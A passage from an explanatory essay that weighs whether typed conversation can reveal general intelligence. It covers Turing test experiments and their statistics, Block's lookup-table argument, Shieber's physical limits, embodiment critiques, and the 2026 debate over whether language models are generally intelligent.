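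People made poor use of them. On a scale where zero means guessing, human judges' sensitivity fell from 1.36 with GPT-4's answers to 0.77 with GPT-5's when they had to find the machine, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to find the human. Each pair contained one human and one machine, so the two tasks are logically identical, yet people did better when asked to find the machine. As a judge, GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks. GPT-4 had done worse than guessing when asked to find the human, because it took the longer answer to be the human one.

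A score of almost exactly 50% doesn't rule out a large difference if few people took part. In the Finnish test, 17 of the 33 interrogators who reached a verdict were right, which fits a true accuracy anywhere from about 34% to 69%. By the usual statistical standard, at least 23 of the 33 would have had to be right to show that they beat chance. If Finns can spot this machine 65% of the time, a group of 33 would reach that threshold only about one time in three, and the machine would "pass" the other two times.

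A rule that passes any machine whose win rate isn't significantly below 50% is easier to pass in a small experiment. In San Diego, GPT-4.5 without a persona prompt won 32 of its 76 games (42%) against Prolific participants, which was not significantly below chance with so few games. If it had won 64 of 152 games, also 42%, it would have failed. Jones and Bergen don't count this as a robust pass, because the students caught the same model easily. They also cite ELIZA's low score as evidence that their experiment could detect a difference. It could detect one as large as ELIZA's, but it might have missed a small one.

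A better test would set in advance how large a difference matters and then include enough games to rule it out. Measuring a win rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 games. LLaMa with a persona prompt played 247, so its 56% win rate is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 62% for that mix of interrogators. This is good evidence that the interrogators as a whole could not pick it out. GPT-4.5 with the prompt played 254 games, and its win rate was so far above 50% that a few more or fewer games would not have changed the conclusion.

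Temtsin and colleagues also measured how often men succeed in Turing's original parlour game. Interrogators identified the man in 16 of 37 games, so the men won 57%. LLaMa's 56% is about the same, and GPT-4.5's 73% is well above it. But 37 games are too few to set a firm pass mark, because the men's true success rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

### Experts, stakes and long sessions

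These experiments don't show how a machine would fare against expert interrogators who had hours to question it and a strong reason to get the answer right. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts, paying for correct verdicts and running longer games. Their own participants received course credit or a fixed fee whatever they decided. Wellyanto and colleagues offered interrogators a modest incentive of $5 for a correct answer in their game of imitating a friend.

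The limited evidence on experts is mixed. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine responses more often than other people did but were no better at recognising human ones. In the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were 79% accurate and those least familiar 64%. In San Diego, people who did research on language models had no clear advantage. But someone can know how a model works without having practised questioning one. A fairer test of expertise would be to teach interrogators the approaches that worked in San Diego and see whether they won more games, as Jones and Bergen also suggest.

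More time may not help much unless interrogators use it well. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the average interrogator asked only about five questions. In New Zealand, people could carry on for as long as they wanted. Only four of the 74 games of both kinds ended within five minutes, but interrogators facing the machine stopped after 14 minutes on average. Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between the length of a conversation and how easy it was to judge. Kapor and Kurzweil's bet allows two hours per witness, eight times as long as the longest games in San Diego. A judge might learn very little from two hours of small talk, but a prepared judge could try dozens of the strange questions that hardly anyone in San Diego asked.

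## The case that language can show almost any mental ability

An interrogator who asks strange questions for two hours can learn what a witness is able to do, as well as whether it is human. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that typed conversation alone could be enough to show that something is generally intelligent, meaning roughly that it can do almost all the mental tasks a person can do.

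They claim that text is enough to show general intelligence, but not that anything needs text to be intelligent. Someone who never learnt to read, or who refuses to type, may be as clever as anybody. Some text, such as a post recommending a camera lens, is very weak evidence of general intelligence. The claim depends on how much a questioner could find out by choosing the questions and checking the answers.

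### One channel, two tests

The Turing test is only one way to use typed conversation, which can also test specific abilities such as addition. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness gets a sum wrong by a hundred. An interrogator trying to identify a human should count the error slightly in the witness's favour, but one testing addition should mark it wrong.

Many complaints about the Turing test are therefore about what the interrogator is looking for. If the interrogator marks answers for correctness, it doesn't matter whether the witness had a childhood, and a machine doesn't need to hide its speed. The *Science* article that CHIA summarised suggests asking whether an AI system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. An examiner could check much of that by typing questions. A request for a sonnet has no single right answer, but a reader can still judge whether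 the sonnet is good instead of whether a person wrote it.

### Descartes and Turing

The idea that conversation reveals a general ability is much older than computers. In 1637 the French philosopher René Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and gave two ways to expose them. First, he argued, a machine could never arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. It might speak when touched, asking what the person wanted or crying out in pain depending on the place. Second, it would fail at some tasks however well it did others, just as a clock keeps time better than people do but can do nothing else.

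Both tests rest on the same reasoning. Descartes thought a machine needed a separate arrangement of parts for each thing it did, so no machine could have enough parts for every situation in life. People, he thought, could apply reason to any situation. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that language impressed him because it showed people could respond appropriately in an unlimited variety of circumstances. He did not consider speech itself essential, pointing out that people born deaf invent signs to make themselves understood, while magpies and parrots pronounce words without showing that they understand them.

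Dennett credits Descartes with anticipating the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that Descartes would have accepted it as a good test of his belief that no machine can think. If so, language models are evidence against that belief, because they reply sensibly to nearly anything people say to them. Someone who still believes that machines cannot think has to give up Descartes's view that only reason could produce such replies.

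Turing used the same generality to argue for his game. He wrote that the question-and-answer method seemed suitable for "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His examples were a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. In the chess problem, the interrogator has only a king, the witness has a king and a rook, and it is the witness's turn. After 15 seconds the witness moves the rook and announces mate.

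The answer is correct because the rook attacks the whole back row and the witness's king guards the three squares in front of it. Neither player needs a board, and anyone who knows the rules can check the move. The sonnet is a weaker example because refusing to write one doesn't show whether the witness can. Turing deliberately left out physical abilities so that the test wouldn't penalise a man for being slower than an aeroplane.

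### A few unrestricted questions

Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, argued that a few unrestricted questions can probe a vast range of abilities, so it doesn't matter that no interrogator could ask about every field of human endeavour. Suppose an interrogator types, "My sister has promised to pay me back on the 30th of February. Should I be pleased?" To answer well, the witness needs to know something about the calendar and how people joke about money, and to realise that the sister probably knows the date doesn't exist. The interrogator can then ask what difference it would make if she had said the 29th. Somebody could write a program to handle that one joke, but the witness doesn't know in advance which question the interrogator will ask.

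Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quantifies this kind of inference. He compares it to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, a large part of the board is probably red, even though the darts touched only 100 points. If a program can handle only half of all possible conversations, its chance of handling at least 75 out of 100 random ones is less than about 1 in 500 by Shieber's formula. The formula is cautious, and an exact calculation gives about 1 in 3.5 million. For 750 out of 1,000, even the cautious figure is about 1 in 10^27.

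The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the questions are random. In San Diego, most interrogators made small talk, which tests only a narrow range of abilities. A program's makers can also steer the questions towards subjects they have prepared it for, which Shieber calls a "cooked demo". Anyone who later reads the transcript sees good answers and cannot tell that the questioner avoided difficult questions. The person who chose the questions therefore has better evidence than a reader, even though both have seen the same words.

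### Writing a puzzle down

The questions can go beyond ordinary conversation. If somebody can describe a problem completely in symbols, they can type it, and a witness can type the solution. Chess positions, proofs, computer programs and plans for emptying a burning building can all take this form. Turing's paper gives an example from inside a computer, where the instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 is written as 6809430217. The last two digits specify the operation.

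The questioner can often check the result without trusting the witness's account of it, for example by running a program to see whether it works or going through a proof line by line.

A puzzle about a picture shows how the conversion works. Six roads run between six numbered towns: 1–4, 2–3, 4–6, 2–5, 1–6 and 3–5. Can a driver get from town 1 to town 2? On a map, anyone would see that the roads form two separate triangles, so the driver can't. In text, the witness has to work out that the roads from town 1 lead only to 4 and 6, and that those two lead only to each other and back to 1.

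A questioner can even test for an ability that she doesn't have. Shieber borrows a puzzle from computer science about two networks, like maps with thousands of towns. The witness says that no renumbering of the towns would turn one map into the other. The questioner can't compare such large maps herself, but she can secretly choose one, renumber its towns at random, send the witness the new list of roads and ask which map it came from.

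If the maps differ and the witness can tell them apart, it will be right every time. If they are the same map with different numbers, it can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Examiners need methods like this to test a machine that is better than they are at something.

What someone sees can also be written as symbols. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call them unintelligent for seeing this way. A picture 100 dots wide and 100 dots high can be written as a string of 10,000 ones and zeros, which anybody could paste into a chat window.

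But turning a task into text can make it much harder. Most people would recognise a face in a picture at once but would never find it in the same picture written as a string of digits. A witness that fails the typed version may therefore still have the ability, while success is good evidence of the ability in any format, provided nobody gave the witness the answer. Typing is a poor way to show quick physical control, since a witness could describe perfectly how to catch a ball without being able to catch one.

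### A table of every conversation

Block's Martians are part of an argument against the view that behaviour alone can establish intelligence. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a limited number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who write down every conversation in which one side's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say.

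A simple machine stores the whole list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the second line. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth. It can continue for the full hour, whatever the interrogator asks. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

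This is the lookup table, and Shieber traces an early sketch of it to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956. Block needs only one case in which all the replies are sensible and the thing producing them has no intelligence. He doesn't use it to show that machines cannot think. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked differently from ours, and he allows that a machine able to learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own.

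In his other example, a man called Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he seems to be a genius. The games do show intelligence, but it is the grandmasters' intelligence. The same happens when somebody pastes a language model's answers into a chat and takes the credit. Text can be excellent evidence that something intelligent produced it and still be misleading about who or what that was.

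In February 2026 the philosopher Tim Maudlin restated the lookup-table argument in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He wrote that a big enough table could do any task that people can set and answer by keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. He also argued that a shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough if the shopper learns that many people are making convincing fakes. Similarly, Maudlin thinks good answers are no longer enough to show intelligence once we know that engineers built a machine to produce them. With a human being, we already have reason to think that the answers come from a mind like our own.

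### How big the table would be

Block's machine is logically possible, but nobody could build it because its table would be too large. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, but there are still about 2^1000, or roughly 10^301, possible lines of questioning that are 1,000 characters (about 200 words) long. Even if the table used only one atom for each line of questioning, covering about 266 characters would take all of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

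Shieber made the same point while allowing far more storage. He assumed that a machine could store one bit in the smallest volume physics allows and use the entire universe. That gives at most 10^200 bits, enough for about 670 characters of questions, which take less than a minute to say aloud. A better estimate of the physical limit is about 10^120 bits, enough for 400 characters. Even if the first estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the questions would exceed what the table could hold within 4,000 characters, or about four minutes of speech.

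A table that large would also be too slow, because most of its answers would take billions of years to arrive, even at the speed of light. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated that this delay cuts the longest conversation the table could handle from about 37 seconds to 27. At a more realistic storage density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a table reaching a mile in every direction could handle less than six seconds of conversation.

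Block expected this kind of objection, and his rough estimate was 10^1500 conversations. One of his replies was that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole table could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that the limit of 10^120 bits would hold even then.

Block also suggested a smaller machine that combines a modest table with tricks like ELIZA's. The machine needn't be perfect to do as well as people, who get bored, ramble and misread things in long conversations. This approach might therefore work in a test of humanlikeness, but it wouldn't help the machine answer a questioner who wants to know whether the driver can reach town 2.

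The argument from size applies to real machines, including language models. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes. A table of that size could hold a one-bit answer to every possible line of questioning only up to about 44 characters, the length of a short sentence. A model that keeps giving good answers to long and varied questions cannot have stored them all in advance, so it must be working some of them out. It may well have stored answers to common questions, though, which is a good reason to ask it new ones.

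### What is left for Block

Block's best reply is that his point is about concepts. If intelligence meant the ability to reply sensibly, his machine would be intelligent by definition, even if it were impossible to build. It obviously isn't intelligent, so intelligence must mean something more. Shieber agrees that such a machine is conceivable, so passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He claims only to have shown that Block's argument doesn't stop the test from being very strong evidence of it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes even the point about concepts and argues that the machine's fault lies in its use of language rather than in its inner workings.

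Shieber explains the disagreement with two comparisons. Some philosophers think intelligence is like a bad cold. A child can cough and complain without being ill, because a cold also requires a germ. Others think it is like fluency in Italian. It makes no sense to say that someone who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour is only pretending to be fluent. Dennett belongs to the second group, and Shieber quotes his view that the Turing test is "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking".

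Shieber's reply is the more useful one for judging a real witness, just as a footprint is good evidence of a foot even though the wind could conceivably have shaped the sand. But his reply rules out only one kind of mindless machine. Block described another, which predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It could keep going for years without a table. Block thought it would merely be calculating, even when it typed out your philosophy. He also suggested that a computer that reproduced your psychology step by step might not be thinking, though he later told Shieber that this went too far.

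Maudlin argues similarly. He accepts that the table would be larger than the universe but thinks its size is irrelevant. He says language models show that a much smaller unintelligent system can give mostly good answers. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. He needs a separate reason to think so, and the table can't provide one because it could never exist.

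### An alien on the radio

Maudlin was responding to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* arguing that current language models are generally intelligent. It was written by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, who is not the Ben Bergen of the San Diego experiments. They start from how we judge whether other people understand. We go by what people do and say and how they solve problems, rather than looking inside their heads, and the evidence builds up even though no single test is decisive. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

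They look for both breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each area. A pocket calculator has superhuman depth in one area but no breadth. They don't require perfection, since no human knows everything or can do every mental task.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence used by Chen and colleagues. The first, which they call the Turing-test level, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, though they wrote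 before AI made most of its mathematical discoveries of 2026.

The second tier is much better evidence than the first. ELIZA could keep a conversation going but could not have solved an olympiad problem, and an examiner can mark a solution without considering whether a person wrote it. However, the problems come from an area where answers are unusually easy to mark, so a high score is weaker evidence of practical judgment than of mathematical ability.

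Some critics object that language models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call a brain kept alive in a vat intelligent, or an alien that had no body and spoke to us only by radio. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and whom nobody thought less intelligent for it. They conclude that general intelligence doesn't depend on being able to move.

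The alien is a good example for the claim about text, because the listener has only text to judge by. If the alien answered every question well for an hour, Shieber's limits would rule out a lookup table, since aliens have to obey the same physics. Maudlin would be readier to call the alien intelligent than a computer, because it had presumably evolved much as we did. But a listener who has only the radio signal can't know that, since the replies might come from a computer the aliens built.

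Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, found a problem with the definition. Chen and colleagues begin by describing general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, an alien without a body might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. They can reply that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, but then they have to say how many it allows. *Turing cycles* (2026), one of the published replies, doubts that Chen and colleagues are asking the right question.

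Hawking is a weaker example than the alien. Will Conner, who also commented at Daily Nous, complained that the comparison treats Hawking like a brain in a vat, when he was a human being with a body who set his own goals and acted on them. Hawking had spent a lifetime acting in the world and learning from the results. Conner added that many people think intelligence needs a body because it may require responding to feedback from one's surroundings.

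The complaint is fair, but it concerns how a mind becomes or stays intelligent. Hawking's case shows that a person who already has great abilities can demonstrate many of them through text. It doesn't show that a mind could develop without a body, because his developed in one. A physicist who knew him only through typed messages could have asked about black holes, checked the mathematics in his answers and concluded that he understood physics, without knowing anything about his body.

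## The case that language shows too little

Critics of the argument for text think typed answers leave out too much. They object that some abilities can't be shown in text, that it is possible to produce the right words without having the ability they suggest, and that a good answer is weaker evidence from a machine than from a person.

### The Total Turing Test

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) called Turing's typed game a "pen-pal" test and pointed out that people also recognise objects, pick them up and use them. He proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot has to do everything people can do in the real world, and nobody should be able to tell its behaviour from a person's. The robot doesn't have to look human.

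Harnad thought that a test of only some abilities would let through too many wrong designs. He compared it to looking for laws of motion that cover only some movements of some objects. Countless false laws would fit those few cases, and most would fail when applied to the rest.

Harnad also wanted a test that would withstand the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines answering Chinese messages by following written rules for matching symbols. His replies convince Chinese readers that he understands the language, but he doesn't. He concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand it either. Harnad accepts this argument against the typed test, but he thinks it fails against a robot that can see, because Searle would have to see too if he did everything the machine does.

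A common reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man inside doesn't. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, recalls making this reply in 2002. He also called the room a ludicrous example, because a person would need decades to work through the rules. ChatGPT, whose rules are 175 billion learned numbers, later answered at the speed of conversation. By his old argument, it understands Chinese. But Brooks thinks it doesn't, and he admits that his two positions are inconsistent.

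The Chinese room matters less to whether a system has general intelligence than to whether it has a mind. Harnad treats intelligence, understanding and having a mind as the same thing, but what a system can do is a narrower question. If the room produces a correct proof of a new theorem, it can prove theorems, whether or not Searle understood the proof.

Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass even the typed test without a robot's abilities. He wrote that it is hard to imagine how something could chat sensibly about objects "till doomsday" if it had never encountered any. Learning words only from other words would be like learning a language from a dictionary written in that language, where every definition leads to more words the reader doesn't know. He called this the symbol grounding problem.

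Language models now talk well about objects they have never touched. This counts against Harnad's prediction and means that good conversation isn't reliable evidence of physical skills. If he had been right, a good pen pal would have given indirect evidence that it could also handle objects, which would make text a better test than its critics think. Brooks, who had long argued that language depends on experience of the world, concedes that such arguments are "challenged or broken".

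In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, the philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) pointed out that Harnad held that no behaviour gives even probable evidence of a mind. If so, the Total Turing Test, which adds a robot's behaviour to a pen pal's, brings us no closer to knowing whether a mind is there. This is a good objection to it as a test for minds, but not as a test of abilities, since a robot can show that it is able to pick up a cup by doing so.

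French meant his "Flugly" question to catch anything that had not lived as a human. He thought the robot was unnecessary because a rigorous typed test was already too hard to be useful. In *Peeking behind the screen*, he compared such a test to measuring people's strength by asking them to lift a 25-tonne rock, since anyone who lifted it would certainly be strong but nobody ever will.

### Knowledge that words leave out

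*AI and the limits of language* (Browning and LeCun, 2022) argues that language carries only a small part of what people know. Jacob Browning works on the philosophy of AI, and Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta. They point out that every way of recording information leaves something out. Words are good for describing separate things and how they relate, but poor for describing an irregular shape, the brushwork of a painting or the movements of a surfer. Pictures can't show everything either, since nobody can draw "Either Picasso or Twombly". Reading a score differs from hearing the music, and both differ from being able to play it.

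Understanding a sentence also depends on what the reader already knows. "The box was in the pen" is puzzling until the reader thinks of a playpen. Browning and LeCun conclude that a system trained only on language will never approximate human intelligence, however long it is trained. They compare its knowledge to a mirror, which looks deep and can reflect almost anything but is only a centimetre thick.

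They are right that words leave a lot out, though some of their examples are out of date. The models they described could explain long division but not do it, and lost track of a conversation after about a paragraph. The bigger problem is that they asked how much a machine can learn from text, while a questioner wants to know how much text can reveal about a machine, however it learned. Many models now also learn from pictures, and people can still question them by typing.

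Suppose a questioner asks what will happen to a full mug if somebody pushes it until two-thirds of its base is over the edge of a table. If the witness answers that the mug will tip and spill, it has shown some grasp of balance, whether it learned this from handling mugs or from reading, but it hasn't shown that it could catch the mug.

Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), by David Watkins and Stefanie Tellex, rejects outright the idea that language without a body is enough to test intelligence. Language models can write a sonnet, which Turing's witness declined to attempt, but Watkins and Tellex regard them as very sophisticated "calculators" for words.

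Watkins and Tellex need an example of something that does well in language without being intelligent. Elephants show the reverse, that an animal can be clever without language, which is a good reason not to require sonnets in a test of intelligence. The calculator is a poor example too, because it is useless outside arithmetic, whereas a language model can write a sonnet, explain its metre and then correct a computer program.

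The conclusion that language shows too little is much easier to defend if intelligence includes physical skill. Typing cannot show that a witness can tie a shoelace. Experiments are needed to find out whether systems that do well in text can also control a robot.

### Fluency without reasoning

People usually take a fluent sentence as a sign of thought. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, call it a fallacy to assume that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is command of a language's words and rules, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence also takes reasoning, knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

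Formal competence is enough to choose "are" rather than "is" in the sentence "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", even though the nearest noun is singular. Working out where to go if the cabinet is locked takes functional competence. A model can have formal competence without functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues mention models that could use the pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly, but had trouble inferring that the semantics was better when told that the syntax was.

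They judged the models of 2023 and early 2024 to be nearly human at the formal part and inconsistent at the rest. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but the two abilities are still different.

Much of the evidence for separating language from thought comes from the human brain. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, describe a network of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, that becomes active when people understand or produce spoken, written or signed sentences. Brain scans show that these areas are largely inactive while people do arithmetic or logic, read computer code, or think about what somebody else believes.

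Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. People with severe aphasia have lost most of their ability to use and understand language, usually after a stroke. Some can still solve mathematical problems, make plans, reason about causes and find their way around.

*Separating logic and language*, by Michalowski, describes a study of two such people, led by researchers at MIT. They saw pairs of number lists, had to find the rule that turned one list into the other, such as reversing the order or removing numbers above a certain value, and then applied it to new lists. The New York Times (2024) gives an example in which people with aphasia see that 123 becomes 321 and work out that 456 becomes 654. The two people in the MIT study did as well as a control group and explained the rules with gestures or sketches. The study shows that people with aphasia can reason this way, though two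 people are too few to show how common the ability is.

These cases show that thinking can survive without language, so a witness who cannot type a sensible reply may still be intelligent. Mahowald and colleagues need the opposite cases, people who talk well but reason badly, to show that fluency is weak evidence of reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues describe such people too. Some genetic disorders, including Williams syndrome, cause intellectual disability but leave language close to typical, and some people with brain damage have trouble solving problems but keep full command of language.

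*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) questions such a clean separation of language and thought. It argues that adults may use different brain mechanisms for the two even if they did not develop separately, and that language may influence thinking in ways that tests of people with aphasia miss. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that growing up without language harms many aspects of cognition, but they add that deaf children who had little access to language for years can still learn mathematics and reason in complex ways. The critics may well be right about how children develop, but an adult could still be fluent without reasoning well.

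It is also unclear how far the brain evidence applies to machines. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a similar separation inside five language models. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, they found a "circuit", a small part of the model that can do the task by itself. The formal circuits shared little with the functional ones or with one another, so the models had no single language network like the brain's. However, formal circuits did better at other formal tasks than at functional ones, which suggests some separation.

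When judging a witness, the difference between fluency and problem-solving matters more than where either happens. If 95% of good reasoners and 90% of poor ones write fluently, fluent writing multiplies the odds that the witness is a good reasoner by only about 1.06. Now suppose the questioner types a number puzzle like the one above, with an unfamiliar rule for rearranging three digits. A good reasoner solves it 80% of the time, while a poor one puts the digits in a random order and is right one time in six. A correct answer then multiplies the odds by 4.8, and three correct answers to puzzles with different rules multiply them by about 110.

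The brain evidence strengthens this inference. If people don't use their language areas to find such rules, a good command of language is unlikely to explain a correct answer. Mahowald and colleagues themselves say that a questioner can probe reasoning through language, but the questioner has to make sure that the puzzle is new and that nobody is helping the witness.

### An octopus on the cable

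In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It never sees the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, until it can answer one islander while pretending to be the other. Then an islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, an example retold in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026). The octopus has no experience of coconuts or catapults, so Bender and Koller argue that it cannot understand the instructions. They think a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

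Bender and Koller allow that the octopus might fool people for a while but expect more complicated questions to expose it, as Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*. That expectation supports the case for questioning, because the islander learns something about what the octopus can do whether it succeeds or fails. If it fails when an islander asks how to make the catapult throw further, a typed question has revealed what it lacks. If it gives advice that works, either it has learned something about catapults from the messages, or giving good advice doesn't require understanding in Bender and Koller's sense.

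There is some evidence that text carries more information about the world than the story suggests. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) cites work by Patel and Pavlick, who found that language models represent colours and directions in an arrangement much like the real one, where orange, for example, lies between red and yellow. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reports that researchers can match the numbers a language model uses to represent words with those a vision model uses for pictures, accurately enough to find the right visual concept from the text alone.

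So the octopus might learn that a coconut is more like a mango than like a hammer, but it still wouldn't know which of the objects floating past was a coconut. In the matching experiments, the vision model provides the connection to pictures, and the octopus has no vision model of the islands.

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) defends a version of Bender and Koller's claim with a proof. The proof concerns what speakers intend, which often goes beyond what their words mean. Someone who writes "It's cold in here" may want a friend to close the window. The proof shows that a system trained on words without their context will represent such intentions poorly, however much text it is trained on. This is a good reason to expect models to misread people, but it has much less bearing on the number puzzle, where the witness is given all the information it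 needs.

### Pigeons and benchmarks

Chen and colleagues' claim that human-level AI had arrived drew several replies in *Nature*. One was by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, who also published a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that language models produce increasingly good statistical approximations of intelligent behaviour, and that Chen and colleagues mistake these approximations for intelligence. They prefer Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

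Quattrociocchi and colleagues' most practical complaint is about benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models. Developers have increasingly trained models on the benchmarks themselves or on closely similar material. A high score may then mean little, as it would for a student who had practised on the exam paper. They cite medical studies in which models did well on tests but became unreliable after minor changes to the questions. These are strong reasons to distrust high scores on familiar questions, but they don't settle what success on unfamiliar ones would show.

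Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that included people from those that didn't. The pigeons could then do this with photographs they had never seen, but that doesn't show that they could reason about people.

But the pigeons did have the ability that the experiment tested. Anyone who thought they had other abilities could test them on other tasks, and they would fail. The example shows why we shouldn't judge general intelligence by one narrow test, but it isn't evidence against using a long and varied series of questions.

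A more recent example is a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when told in the question that the matter was uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this to show that matching answers can hide different ways of judging. They can, but here the difference was visible in the answers to harder questions.

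They were also unimpressed that models had solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In their view, the models had quickly searched and recombined known techniques, and some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had worked on them. That caution was reasonable in early 2026. In May, however, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported. That problem was famous and had been open for 80 years, so a lack of attention can't explain why it was unsolved. Mathematicians also solve many of their own problems by recombining known techniques.

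### One black box or two

Another reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), objects to comparing people and language models by their answers at all. Vannacci argues that only the human mind is a black box, something whose workings we can't see. Nobody fully understands how the brain produces intelligent behaviour, so we have no explanation that competes with intelligence. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text, which Vannacci thinks is enough to explain what they do without assuming intelligence. On this view, showing that a machine is generally intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

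That standard is too strict. A complete account of any machine's mechanism would explain everything the machine did, so no machine could meet the standard, although Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle. A person would also fail it if neuroscientists one day explained every word the person said in terms of brain cells, even though that person would be no less intelligent than before.

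Knowing that a model predicts text also explains less than Vannacci suggests. We can use it to anticipate the kind of output the model will produce, but not to explain how the model gets from 123, 321 and 456 to 654. Hanna and colleagues had to run experiments to find which parts of a model performed even simple tasks. Chen and colleagues add that human intelligence may itself be a sophisticated "stochastic parrot", a phrase critics use for a program that strings words together by probability. This is only a possibility, but it means that describing a model's mechanism doesn't settle whether the model is intelligent.

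Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to treat a language model's text as evidence of thought, because engineers design these models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, and he thinks we should claim no more than that.

Judging intelligence by how human or thoughtful text sounds is circular, since training can improve the sound and nothing else. This is a much smaller problem when answers can be checked against something outside the text. Salvaggio himself accepts this for computer code, which either runs or doesn't, and he sees little difference between a machine that codes and one that behaves as if it can.

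Harnad answers this kind of doubt by saying that we judge other people by their behaviour too, because nobody can check directly whether another person has a mind. He wrote in 1991 that even scientists who studied the brain could not say how it produced a mind, so the feeling that computers work in the wrong way isn't based on knowing how the brain does it. If behaviour is our only reason for believing that other people have minds, he argued, we have no grounds for denying a mind to a robot that behaves the same way.

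But we rely on slightly more than behaviour, because we also know that other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) proposes judging people and machines by the same standard, based on both their answers and how they reach them. On this view, one sign of intelligence is trying things, failing and revising. A mathematician abandons one proof strategy for another, and a program that writes code can run it, read the error messages and make changes. The proposal calls for a record of the failed attempts, because a polished answer might come with an invented account of how its author found it. Much of that record could be text.

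Our knowledge of people matters most when we judge abilities we haven't tested. When someone passes the bar exam, we assume that they can also remember a client's name next week and notice when a question is beyond them, because nearly everyone we have met who could pass such an exam could do those things too. We have much less experience with machines, and it suggests that their abilities don't go together as ours do. The same exam answers can therefore be equally good evidence that a person and a machine can answer legal questions, but much weaker evidence that the machine could run a law office than that the person could.

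## Does success in text carry over to other tasks?

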